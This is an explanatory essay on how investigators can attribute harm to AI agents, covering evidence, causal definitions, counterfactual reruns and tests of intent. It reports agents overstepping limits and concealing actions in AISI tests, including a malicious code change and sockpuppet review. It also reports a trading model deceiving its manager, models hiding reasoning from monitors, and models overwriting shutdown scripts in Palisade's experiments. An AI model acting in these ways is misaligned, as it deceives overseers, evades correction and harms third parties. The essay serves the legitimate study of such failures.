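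Records from machines that A could not alter are the most useful here. An unusual file name or a spelling mistake in a request is much better evidence of which agent was responsible than the name of a popular download tool, because two agents using the same tool will leave nearly identical requests. Even if every detail matches, A's copy of the data may not be the one that did the damage.

### Excluding others with the same access

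The last task is to list everyone else who could have left the same traces and look for evidence that clears each of them. At the company, the list is B, any employee who knows the service account's password, and any outsider who found the debug address.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, faced a similar problem in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge over 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff reviewed the agent's activity and found that it had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub. They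 ended every run within an hour of the alert.

Over the following days, AISI reviewed all 122 runs using automated transcript scans and manual analysis by experts. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The count may be too low, since the scans and the experts may have missed some actions. AISI is also auditing its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour.

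AISI ran the agents itself and had their transcripts, which few victims would have. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report in which one GitHub account proposes the code change and a second endorses it as an apparently independent reviewer. The diagram also includes a summary of the model's reasoning, in which it plans to delay the second account's comment so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The posts alone would not have shown that one agent ran both accounts. The published reasoning is only a summary, though, so readers can't check its wording against what the model wrote.

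AISI reports that one agent left public instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had created, and that later agents found and used them. An account name was therefore no longer enough to show which agent had acted, and investigators had to match each action to a particular run. When someone challenged the malicious code, the agent also edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless, so the page no longer showed what the agent had first posted.

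A full replay of these runs would be very hard, because nobody can restore the live internet of late July or the people who answered the agent. Outsiders can at least read the exact prompt. Schneier points out in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that AISI published it, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done for their own incidents. In some runs AISI had set the prompt up wrongly, and the agent came to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Anyone rerunning the models to see whether they behave the same way would have to include that mistake.

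### Tracing an outside agent to its operator

If the request at 02:14 came from outside the company, there may be no transcript to search. The company would know only what the agent did and which network address it used. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the victim can't see which account is behind the agent. They add that the vendor running the agent's language model has logs linked to customer accounts, but no efficient way to tell which of its many sessions caused the harm.

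Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on it and began to reconstruct what had happened, but it had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible from the attack traffic. Meanwhile, OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own evaluation. The source became clear only when the two companies connected their investigations.

Chocron and colleagues propose linking the two sets of evidence with a canary, a distinctive piece of content that an authorised investigator places where the agent will read it. For instance, the investigator might reply to a scam agent's message with an invented reference number. The agent passes the reply to its language model, so the number ends up in the vendor's logs. The investigator then asks the vendor to search the logs from a narrow period for that number, and the vendor finds the session and the account.

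An operator who wants to hide can rewrite incoming messages to remove odd strings before the model sees them. Chocron and colleagues counter this with canaries based on meaning, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call. The agent needs this information to do its task, so removing it makes the agent less useful. They report near-perfect detection with simple strings when the operator isn't trying to evade it, and say the meaning-based canaries still work when the operator is.

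The method depends on a vendor that keeps logs and searches them honestly, and it doesn't cover operators who run a model on their own machines. The agent also has to read the canary, and it may be gone by the time the company notices the missing data. The company could plant a distinctive false record among its customer data in advance, but if the agent copied the file without opening it, the record would never reach its model or appear in the vendor's logs.

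Even a successful search identifies only an account. Someone may have stolen the account's access key, or the account holder's agent may have caused harm that the holder never wanted.

### How far a match raises the odds

Given the monitor's working script, the probability that A was guilty was 1.6%, because 95 of the 6,035 accusations that came with a script were correct. Now suppose that A's transcript contains a request that matches the script and has passed the checks above. Suppose also that, among accusations with a working script, such a match appears in 90% of cases where the agent is guilty and 0.1% of cases where it is innocent. Some guilty agents have no match because entries are missing from their transcripts, and a few innocent agents have one because, for example, an engineer asked them to test the debug address.

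The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 0.1, or 900:

**odds of guilt = 0.016 × 900 ≈ 14.4, a probability of about 93%**

About 86 of the 95 guilty agents have a matching request, as do about 6 of the 5,940 innocent ones.

These rates are invented, like the earlier ones, and the rate for innocent agents matters most. If 1% of innocent agents had a match, A's probability of guilt would be about 59%, but if 5% did, it would be about 22%. That rate depends on how exact the match is, since many innocent agents may contact the debug address during ordinary work, but few will download the whole customer table from it. The rate is also much higher if the monitor reads A's transcript before writing its script, because it can then build an exploit around whatever A happened to do.

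The calculation also relies on having A's own transcript. Suppose the transcript is lost and the company has only its server log, which shows that the shared service account made the matching request at 02:14. The log would contain the same line if B had sent the request. If B was as likely as A to have taken the data, then the 6,035 accusations include 95 cases in which A took it and another 95 in which B did. The log contains a match in about 86 of A's cases, about 86 of B's and about 6 of the rest. The probability that A took the data therefore falls from 93% to about 48%. If five equally likely agents shared the account, it would be about 20%.

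B's transcript can replace much of the evidence the company lost by having the agents share a login. If B had sent the request, there is a 90% chance that its transcript would contain it. If the investigator searches the transcript and finds no such request, only about 9 of B's 86 cases remain, and the probability that A is guilty rises to roughly 85%. With separate logins, the server log would have identified the sender without either transcript, unless one agent had obtained the other's password.

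## Testing whether the agent's action caused the harm

Even if the investigator has established that A sent the customer file to an outside server at 02:14, it may be unclear whether A's export caused the leak, because the data might have left anyway. In this version of the example, B had a job scheduled for 02:20 that would have sent the same file to the same server. B's job ran but sent nothing, because A had moved the file instead of copying it.

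### The but-for test

Lawyers usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the act. If B had no export scheduled, this test would correctly identify A's export as the cause, since the data would have stayed inside the company without it. But B's job was scheduled, and it would have sent the data to the outside server by 02:20 whatever A did, so by this test A did not cause the leak. Neither did B, because A's export would have gone ahead without B's job.

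*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a well-known example with the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy hadn't thrown. Most people still say that Suzy broke it.

To fix the test, we could describe the harm more precisely, as the data leaving at 02:14. A's export would then pass, but the test would find far too many causes, because anything that shifted the time by a few seconds, such as a slow disk or an engineer's query that held up the server, would also pass.

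The but-for test is still useful for deciding what to fix. The company can correctly conclude from it that shutting down A would not have kept the data from getting out, and that it has to stop B's job as well.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, published a definition of actual cause in 2001 that handles such cases. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. The investigator starts with a causal model, a list of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others. In this case, the file leaves with A if A exports it. It leaves with B if B's job runs and the file has not already left with A. The data is outside the company if the file leaves with either agent.

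Let M be the model, u the background circumstances, X = x the suspected cause (one event or several together) and φ the harm. The symbol ⊨ means that a statement is true in the model, ← means "set to", and ¬ means "not". Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

1. The suspected cause and the harm both happened: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
2. There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, such that holding W at those values and changing X to some other value x′ prevents the harm: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
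3. The suspected cause includes nothing unnecessary, so no smaller part of X meets the other two conditions.

If W is empty, condition 2 is the but-for test. The definition also lets us hold other facts fixed while changing the suspected cause, but only at their actual values. In the company's case, the useful fact to hold fixed is that nothing left with B.

| | File leaves with A | File leaves with B | Data outside |
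|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | no | yes |
| Remove A's export | no | yes | yes |
| Remove A's export, hold "leaves with B" at "no" | no | no | no |
| Remove B's job | yes | no | yes |

Under the third row, A's export is an actual cause. B's job is not, because A's export had already sent the file out, and that remains true whichever facts the investigator holds fixed.

The investigator needs evidence for the fact held fixed. Here that evidence should be in the log of B's job, which would show that the job looked for the file at 02:20 and found nothing. If the investigator knew only that both agents had set out to export the file, the model would give the same result for both.

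Suppose instead that A and B each copied the file and both copies arrived at 02:14. If only one agent had acted, the data would still have got out, and holding other facts fixed doesn't change this. The data would have stayed in if neither had acted, so the two actions together are the cause, and Halpern calls each one "part of a cause". Under the earlier versions of the definition, each action was a cause in its own right.

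The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that also covers this case. Under his test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. A's copy and B's copy were each sufficient alone, so both are causes. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of Wright's test agrees with the definition that Halpern and Pearl were then using.

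The result can depend on which variables the investigator includes. In the case of the two copies, suppose someone adds a variable for "B sent the data and A did not" and defines the data as having left if A sent it or the new variable is true. The new variable was false that night. If the investigator holds it at false and removes A's copy, the data now stays inside, so A becomes the sole cause. Halpern makes the same change in a forest fire example and considers it a strength of the definition, because the choice of variables expresses what the investigator cares about. In an accusation it is a weakness, because whoever builds the model can shift the blame by adding one variable. The company should ask what record supports each variable and whether the verdict changes without that variable.

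### Rerunning the case with one action changed

The definition assumes that the investigator knows the rules connecting the variables. Nobody can write down such rules for an agent whose choices vary from run to run, but the investigator can estimate an action's effect using counterfactual reruns.

The investigator restores the system to its state just before the export. In half the runs A's action goes ahead, and in the other half the investigator replaces it with something harmless, such as a request for a status page. The same agent continues from there each time, and the investigator compares how often the data gets out in each half.

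Restarting an agent can change the result by itself, so the test also needs runs that keep the original action. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied 62 runs in which agents had failed at office tasks for a simulated online shop. When they restarted these runs at a random step with the agent's original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Someone who changed an irrelevant action and saw the same success rate might have credited the change. They therefore subtract the success rate of these unchanged runs, which they call a placebo, from the success rate of runs with a changed action.

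The investigator should also choose the replacement in advance. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that has a language model suggest several replacements for a step and holds the step responsible if at least one of them turns failure into success. That standard is reasonable for finding a repair but too lenient for an accusation, because with enough replacements one is likely to succeed by luck.

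Changing an early step also lets the agent remake every later decision. Suppose A read a billing page at step 200, long before it exported the data. If the investigator restarts from step 200, A may decide against the export in some runs, and reading the billing page will look like a cause of the leak. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) addresses this by restarting from each step in turn to find the last one at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome. Shah tested this rule only on small artificial models with known answers, where it found the right step.

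### A worked example

Suppose B has no export scheduled. The investigator runs the case 50 times with A's export and 50 times without it. The data leaks in 46 of the runs with the export and in 3 of the runs without it, for instance because A sometimes emails the file later.

Pearl's probability of necessity is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the action, given that both happened. Under two conditions, the investigator can calculate it from the two rates:

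**probability of necessity = (rate with the action − rate without it) ÷ rate with the action**

**(0.92 − 0.06) ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.93**

In other words, about 3 of the 46 leaks would have happened anyway, and the other 43 needed the export.

One condition is no confounding, meaning that nothing influences both whether the action happens and whether the harm would follow. Reruns meet this condition because the investigator decides which runs include the export. A comparison of A's past nights might not meet it, for example if A exports files mostly at the end of the month, when staff also move a lot of customer data. Those nights could have more leaks for reasons unrelated to A.

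The formula also requires that the action never prevents a harm that would otherwise have occurred. That requirement could fail if A's export set off an alarm that locked out a thief. The thief might have caused all 3 leaks in the runs without the export, and the alarm would have stopped every one. Then none of the 46 leaks would have happened without the export, and the probability of necessity would be 1. Under the bounds in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), if there is no confounding but the action might sometimes prevent the harm, the probability of necessity is between 0.93 and 1.

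The formula was designed for cases where the circumstances fully determine what happens, which may not be true of an agent that chooses partly at random. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) drops the requirement that the action never prevents the harm. It requires only that, in any given circumstances, the harm is at least as probable with the action as without it. The result for A changes little. If chance decides each run independently, the probability that the data would have stayed in without the export is 47 out of 50, or 0.94.

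The number of runs matters more here. With 50 runs on each side, the true rates could plausibly be as far apart as 97% and 2% or as close as 81% and 16%. The closer pair gives a probability of necessity of about 0.80, which still favours the view that A's export caused the leak. The investigator should report the range along with the 0.93.

The calculation assumes that A exported the data. The probability of that was also 93%, by coincidence, after the investigator had matched the monitor's script to A's transcript. If both figures were right, the probability that A exported the data and that the export made the difference would be a little under 90%.

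If B's job is scheduled for 02:20 after all, the data gets out in nearly every run, with or without A's export. The formula then gives about zero, so A is cleared, as it was under the but-for test. To apply Halpern's definition, the investigator keeps B's job from sending anything in both sets of runs, because it sent nothing that night. The data then gets out in 46 of 50 runs with A's export and 3 of 50 without it, as before.

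### How often plausible diagnoses fail

A cause that a monitor names after reading a transcript is a hypothesis, and many such hypotheses fail when tested. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for debugging teams of agents in which one agent plans the work and instructs the others. The system splits the record of a failed run wherever the team made a new plan. For each part, a language model proposes a step that caused the failure. The system then rewrites the plan or instruction at that step and reruns the team from there three times, keeping everything before it unchanged.

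A diagnosis passes if at least two of the three runs succeed. It fails if the agents carried out the change in at least two runs but still made little or no progress. Using GPT-4o on three sets of research tasks, the system tested 234 diagnoses, of which 49 passed, 46 failed, and 16 led to some progress without success. The other 123 were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the change. About 41% of the 111 diagnoses with a clear result failed.

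In one failed diagnosis, on a question about a train timetable, the model attributed the error to the web-browsing agent not finding a data file, but the agent had already opened that file. When told to open it, the agent opened it again, and the team of agents still got the answer wrong. In an inconclusive case, the browsing agent needed to jump to the bottom of an article but had no tool for that. Ma and colleagues later added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, after which the system could solve three of the previously inconclusive cases.

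DoVer had no placebo runs, so some diagnoses may have passed by luck. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much luck matters in *Repair or Resample?*, using 536 failures by three multi-agent systems on web tasks. They reran each task from the start with the model's randomness setting at zero, and the same failure came back only 67.97% of the time. Feeding the agents their recorded results up to a chosen point raised this to 80.78%. A single targeted change at a suspicious step then repaired 20.15% of failures, while the best method that restarted the whole task repaired 6.90% in up to three attempts.

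Canale and Soulis tested 13 more recent models. Each model read a whole failed run and chose one step and one replacement action. Grok 4.7's changes helped most, raising the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, but the differences between models were too uncertain to support a ranking. For 5 of the 62 failures, no model proposed a change that worked. In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash proposed a different refund amount. The agent failed all five runs with that change but succeeded in three of five with its original action. Five runs are too few to prove that the change made things worse, but it clearly didn't fix the failure.

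A successful repair shows where someone could have prevented the harm, which may not be where it began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the payment fixes the outcome. In the company's case, either replacing A's export or closing the debug address the day before might prevent the leak, and the rerun does not show who should have acted.

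Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for the first action after which an agent could no longer reach the correct result. In simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, they found such an action in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing. A data leak should be easier to trace because it requires an action. But if A is accused of neglecting to close the debug address, the investigator may find no single step to change.

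Naagarajan and Streif also found that a rule that always blames the last step, without reading the run, agreed with the labels on their tests 67% to 96% of the time. The same rule did little better than chance on failures where replay could confirm the decisive step. A high score against labels written by people who only read the transcripts is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can find causes.

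### Systems that cannot be restored

A rerun is only as good as the restored copy. Luan and colleagues' method depends on resetting, isolating or restoring every outside system that matters, and Shah used only imitation tools. If A contacted a stranger's server, the investigator can reuse the responses stored in the transcript only while A repeats its original requests. If A makes a different request, the transcript contains no response to it, and the investigator has to invent one.

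Even a copy that looks perfect may behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test system whose tools failed at random. The restored copies matched the saved states exactly, but 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run when the tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 differed when the tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference.

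To find this problem, the investigator has to run an unchanged copy and compare it with what happened on the night. Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed it, because they all had the same error. In this test the final outcome was the same in every case and no language model was involved, so it is unknown how often such differences would change a verdict about an agent.

### Agents that find another way

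If the investigator blocks A's export, A may try another route. Suppose it uses a backup server and the data still gets out in 40 of 50 runs. The probability of necessity for the export is then (0.92 − 0.80) ÷ 0.92, or about 0.13. This low figure means only that A did not need the export route.

To test A's conduct as a whole, the investigator can remove A's access to the customer data and run the case again. If the leaks fall to 3 in 50, A's conduct made the difference even though no single request did. Deleting the export from the transcript and reasoning about the remaining steps would not reveal this. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) makes the same point about agents given false information. An edited record cannot show whether the agent would have passed the error on or recovered from it, so someone has to let the agent continue.

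### Harm spread over many agents

When many agents contribute to a harm, removing one of them may not prevent it. Suppose a server crashes if ten or more agents send it large requests at once, and twelve do. Removing any one agent leaves eleven, and the server still crashes. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, any three agents together are a cause, because removing three leaves nine. Each of the twelve is therefore part of a cause, but the definition does not measure how much each contributed.

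Rerunning the agents one at a time does not help here. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes a method called C3 that holds everything before one agent's decision fixed, tries other actions for that agent and compares the results. In the server example, C3 would find no effect for any of the twelve agents.

Shah divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. For every possible order of the contributors, it measures how much each one changes the probability of harm when added to those before it, then averages each contributor's results. Each of the twelve agents would get an equal share. Shah tested the method on an artificial case in which two steps both had to go wrong for the harm to occur. It gave them 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct equal split.

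The number of runs needed rises quickly with the number of agents. Twelve agents can be present or absent in 4,096 combinations, so testing each combination 50 times would take 204,800 runs. Shah therefore estimates the shares from a random sample of orders, which makes the estimates less precise.

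## Judging what the agent was aiming at

Suppose the investigators have established that A sent the customer file to an outside server, and that the data would otherwise have stayed inside the company. They still have to find out why A sent it. A had been working on a billing test that kept failing, so it may have uploaded the file to an outside service that checks data for errors. It may have wanted the customer records themselves. It may have mistaken the records for made-up test data. Or it may have read a page where an attacker had planted a comment with instructions to upload the file, and followed them.

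The server log would look the same in all four cases, but the company would need to respond differently to each. If A wanted the records, every other system it works on is at risk. If it obeyed a planted comment, B might do the same, and replacing A with another agent would not help much.

### Aims, means and side effects

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. He intends to collect the money, but the loss of the car is only a side effect.

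The means to an end count as intended too. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes. On Ward and colleagues' account, the robot intends all of these steps, even though it wants them only as a means of fetching the coffee. An agent can therefore intend to resist being shut down without caring about its own survival.

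Lawyers say that a person has direct intent when they want an outcome. Indirect intent covers side effects that are almost certain, such as the deaths on board when someone bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it. A monitor that accuses A of intending the leak should specify which kind of intent it means, because an agent that knowingly exposes customer data to fix a test is still dangerous even if exposing the data wasn't its goal.

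An agent can also act deliberately for someone else's purpose. If A uploaded the file to follow an instruction in a planted comment, A intended the upload, but the purpose behind it was the attacker's. An accusation that leaves this out directs the company to the wrong problem.

### When an outcome counts as intended

Halpern's work on actual causes also led to a definition of intention. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner propose, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had its action made no difference to that outcome. Ward and colleagues put the same idea another way, saying that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it under another action would make that action just as good for the agent.

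Let a be what the agent did, a′ an alternative and O a set of outcomes. EU stands for expected utility, which is how much the agent values each possible result, weighted by how likely it thinks that result is. The agent intended to affect the outcomes in O if

**EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed as a would have left it)**

and no smaller part of O satisfies the condition. To have intended one particular result, the agent must also have thought it possible and valued it at least as highly as the other possible results. This last requirement covers the surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

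To apply this to A, suppose it values a passing test at 10 points, places no value on anyone getting the records, and loses 1 point for the effort of uploading the file. The upload fixes the test, so it is worth 9 points, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the test were certain to pass anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and A would have no reason to upload, so A intended to fix the test. If strangers were certain to get the records anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and A would still upload, so A did not intend strangers to have the records. The results are reversed for an agent that values strangers having the records and not the test passing.

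Now suppose A values both outcomes at 10 points each, so the upload is worth 19. If only one outcome is guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 10, and A still uploads. An investigator who guaranteed one outcome at a time would therefore conclude that A intended neither. Doing nothing becomes the better choice, at 20 points, only when both are guaranteed, so both belong to the smallest set that satisfies the condition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the same point with the example of a man who bombs a lunch table to kill two people and would have done it to kill either one.

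What an agent is judged to intend also depends on which alternative its action is compared with. In another of their examples, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is a different job at the same pay. For A, the investigator can compare the upload with using an error checker that runs inside the company. Both would fix the test, so the comparison isolates A's reason for choosing the route that let the data out. That reason might be speed or the records.

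These definitions use the agent's own utilities and probabilities. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him that way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Likewise, if A believed that the customer file held invented records, A did not intend to expose real ones.

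Ward and colleagues object that, under the 2018 definition, an agent can intend something it cannot influence. Their example is a video recommender that is rewarded when the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which the recommender cannot cause. Because this is the best possible result for the recommender, the 2018 definition counts it as intended. Ward and colleagues' definition avoids this problem, because they prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. That model can be wrong, so an agent can also intend a theft that fails.

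### Changing what the agent stands to gain

Nobody can look up how many points A assigns to a passing test, so Ward and colleagues offer a version that relies on behaviour alone. The investigator guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent acts differently. If it does, the agent had been acting at least partly to bring about that outcome.

In the video game CoinRun, the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of each level. One trained agent reliably reached it. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end of the level. The agent had learned to go right, but researchers could not have told this from its earlier successes, because going right had also led to the coin.

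They also tried the test on GPT-4, now an old model. When a user asked about chewing aspirin during a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised taking the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 gave its first answer to get the user medical help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said "banana", but continued if the user said "apple".

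The test gave a doubtful result in another case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that it may have recognised this but put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful only once the user mentioned C-4 explicitly.

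An investigator testing A could easily make this mistake. Telling A that the customer data is already public might stop the upload because the message draws attention to the danger, but A would seem to have stopped because stealing the data no longer served a purpose. It is safer to change the situation itself, for instance by repairing the billing test, without adding any text that mentions the data. Even then, the behavioural test matches the formal definition only for an agent that always chooses the best action, however the situation changes, and language models do this only approximately.

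### A measure of how hard the agent tried

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare what an agent did with the best and worst it could have done. Let P_agent be the probability that the harm follows if the agent behaves as it does. P_max is the probability if it does everything possible to bring the harm about, and P_min the probability if it does everything possible to avoid it. They define an intention quotient:

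**intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) ÷ (P_max − P_min)**

A quotient near 1 means the agent acted almost as though it were trying to cause the harm. The investigator has to read the quotient together with the range P_max − P_min, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the scope of agency. The range measures how much the agent's choices could affect the result.

| | P_agent | P_min | P_max | Quotient | Range |
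|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A can reach the whole database | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| The company has locked most export routes | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

In the first case, A could have kept the risk of a leak down to 5% but behaved in a way that raised it to 80%. This is evidence that A was aiming at the leak, or at something that required it. The second case has a higher quotient but is very weak evidence, because even an agent determined to leak the data could have added only five percentage points to the risk. The quotient is also more sensitive to small changes in the results when the range is small. If A had leaked the data in 8 runs out of 100 instead of 10, the second quotient would drop from 1 to 0.6. A two-run drop in the first case would lower the quotient only from 0.94 to 0.91.

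Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on an icy road, with a parked truck blocking the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the range was 0.18, well below the 0.5 they required, so they judged the evidence insufficient. They then varied the ice, the truck and the pedestrian's caution to create similar scenarios in which the car had more control. With 21 scenarios, the quotient was 0.86 and the range 0.52, and they concluded that the car's behaviour showed evidence of intent to hit the pedestrian. A second driving program had a quotient of 0.14. A third program's quotient settled at about 0.53, and the result was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios.

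The method needs a complete model of the environment, which nobody has for a company's network. An investigator could still estimate the three probabilities for A by rerunning the task with A unchanged, with a copy told to leak the data, and with a copy told to fix the test without leaking the data. The estimates would be rough, since the copy told to leak the data might refuse.

A high quotient also doesn't distinguish an aim from a side effect. If the quickest way to fix the test is to upload the whole customer file, an agent trying only to fix the test will score as highly as one trying to steal the data. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reveal what the agent believed and claim only "incomplete evidence" of intent. *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's 2025 doctoral thesis, proposes using the two figures to help determine responsibility after an unintended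 harm, a more modest use than proving a motive.

### What the agent wrote before it acted

An agent's transcript may seem to show conclusively what it was aiming at, because the model writes out its reasoning before each action. In a simulated trading firm, for example, a model made a trade on an insider tip and then had to report to its manager. It wrote in its reasoning that it could not admit to using the tip and would come up with a different explanation. Investigators rarely get such clear evidence of what a human trader was thinking.

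That example comes from *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at AISI. The review also describes evidence that written reasoning leaves out much of what influences a model. In one study, researchers added hints about the right answer to multiple-choice questions. The models often switched to the hinted answer but mentioned the hint in their reasoning only 20% to 30% of the time. In other work, researchers monitored models' reasoning to prevent cheating, and the models appeared to learn to keep their intentions out of it. A company that trains its agents to avoid being flagged by the monitor could therefore destroy the evidence the monitor relies on.

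Finding a written plan is much stronger evidence of intent than finding none is of innocence. Suppose that agents seeking the data write down a plan to take it in 25% of cases, and that innocent agents write something that looks like such a plan in 0.5%. If the investigator starts from a 50% probability that A wanted the data, finding a plan raises it to 98%, while finding none lowers it only to 43%. The 25% comes from the multiple-choice study and the other assumptions are invented, but the imbalance remains as long as guilty agents often don't write down their motives.

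The plan should also match what A did next. If A writes "I need the customer table" and then loads the table into the billing test, the sentence supports the innocent explanation. An explanation A gives when someone asks about the upload is weaker evidence than reasoning it wrote beforehand, as the trading model's report to its manager shows.

### Persistence and concealment

If the first upload fails and A tries two more routes, it evidently needs something that the upload provides. But an agent would persist in this way whether it wanted to fix the test or get the data. Persistence helps distinguish these aims only once the innocent purpose no longer applies. If the billing test passes at 02:10 and A is still trying to upload the file at 02:14, debugging no longer explains the attempt.

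Concealment is better evidence of what an agent knew than of what it wanted. The agent in AISI's tests that edited its earlier posts probably recognised that people would object to them, but an agent that had caused harm by mistake might also try to hide it. It also matters whom the agent was hiding from. In a hacking exercise, avoiding detection by the target may be part of the task, but the task is less likely to explain why an agent deleted records that only its own operator would read.

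Leaving something out is weaker evidence of intent to deceive than actively hiding it. In an experiment that Summerfield and colleagues criticise, a model wrote positive comments about a car company's research on request. When later asked to report any unethical requests, it didn't mention this one. The researchers called this spontaneous deception, but the model may not have regarded the request as unethical. If A's final report omits the upload, the investigator should check whether A normally lists such steps. Deleting the log entry for the upload would be much more suspicious.

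### Palisade's shutdown experiments

The best-known dispute over an AI system's motive concerns experiments by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Models solved a series of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they received a message saying that running the command again would trigger a script to shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Some models did so by overwriting the script.

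Palisade first described its shutdown experiments in a 2025 post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. The later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials.

These figures fell when Palisade told the models, in the user's message, to accept shutdown. GPT-5 then resisted in 0% of trials, o3 in 2% and Grok 4 in 72%. When the message also told the model to comply even if its task was unfinished, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials. That fell to 2% when the message added that this instruction took priority over all others.

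Google DeepMind's interpretability team then examined the same set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning showed a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that accepting shutdown took priority. Thorstad adds that three leading models stopped resisting completely when the team explained that they could comply by continuing to request problems. They also stopped when the team told them they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped.

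The result with the replacement message is the most informative about motive. On learning that it will be wiped, a model should resist more if it is trying to preserve itself, but has no reason to if it is trying to finish its maths problems. The result counts against a strong drive for survival, at least in these models and this task.

In reply, one of Palisade's researchers agreed that the resistance came largely from a drive to complete the task and said Palisade had never claimed otherwise. The researcher called such demonstrations useful but insufficient, and said a real explanation requires a much better understanding of models' motives and how training shapes them. The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggested, and disagree mainly about what the clarified instructions prove.

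Some critics of the DeepMind team's reading argue that obeying an explicit order doesn't show that a model had no motive to stay on, because it may still see staying on as useful for its goal, but not useful enough to outweigh the order. They also doubt that the original instruction to allow shutdown was ambiguous. One way to make progress, based on Ward and colleagues' test, is to keep the instruction the same and remove the benefit of staying on. If the remaining problems were already solved and the model still blocked the script, finishing the task could not be the reason.

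Palisade found that the models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally come from the developer, than when it appeared in the user's message. Neither a wish to survive nor a wish to finish the task obviously predicts this. An investigator who reruns A with a changed instruction should therefore also try moving and rewording it, in case its position explains the result.

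### The comparison with ape-language research

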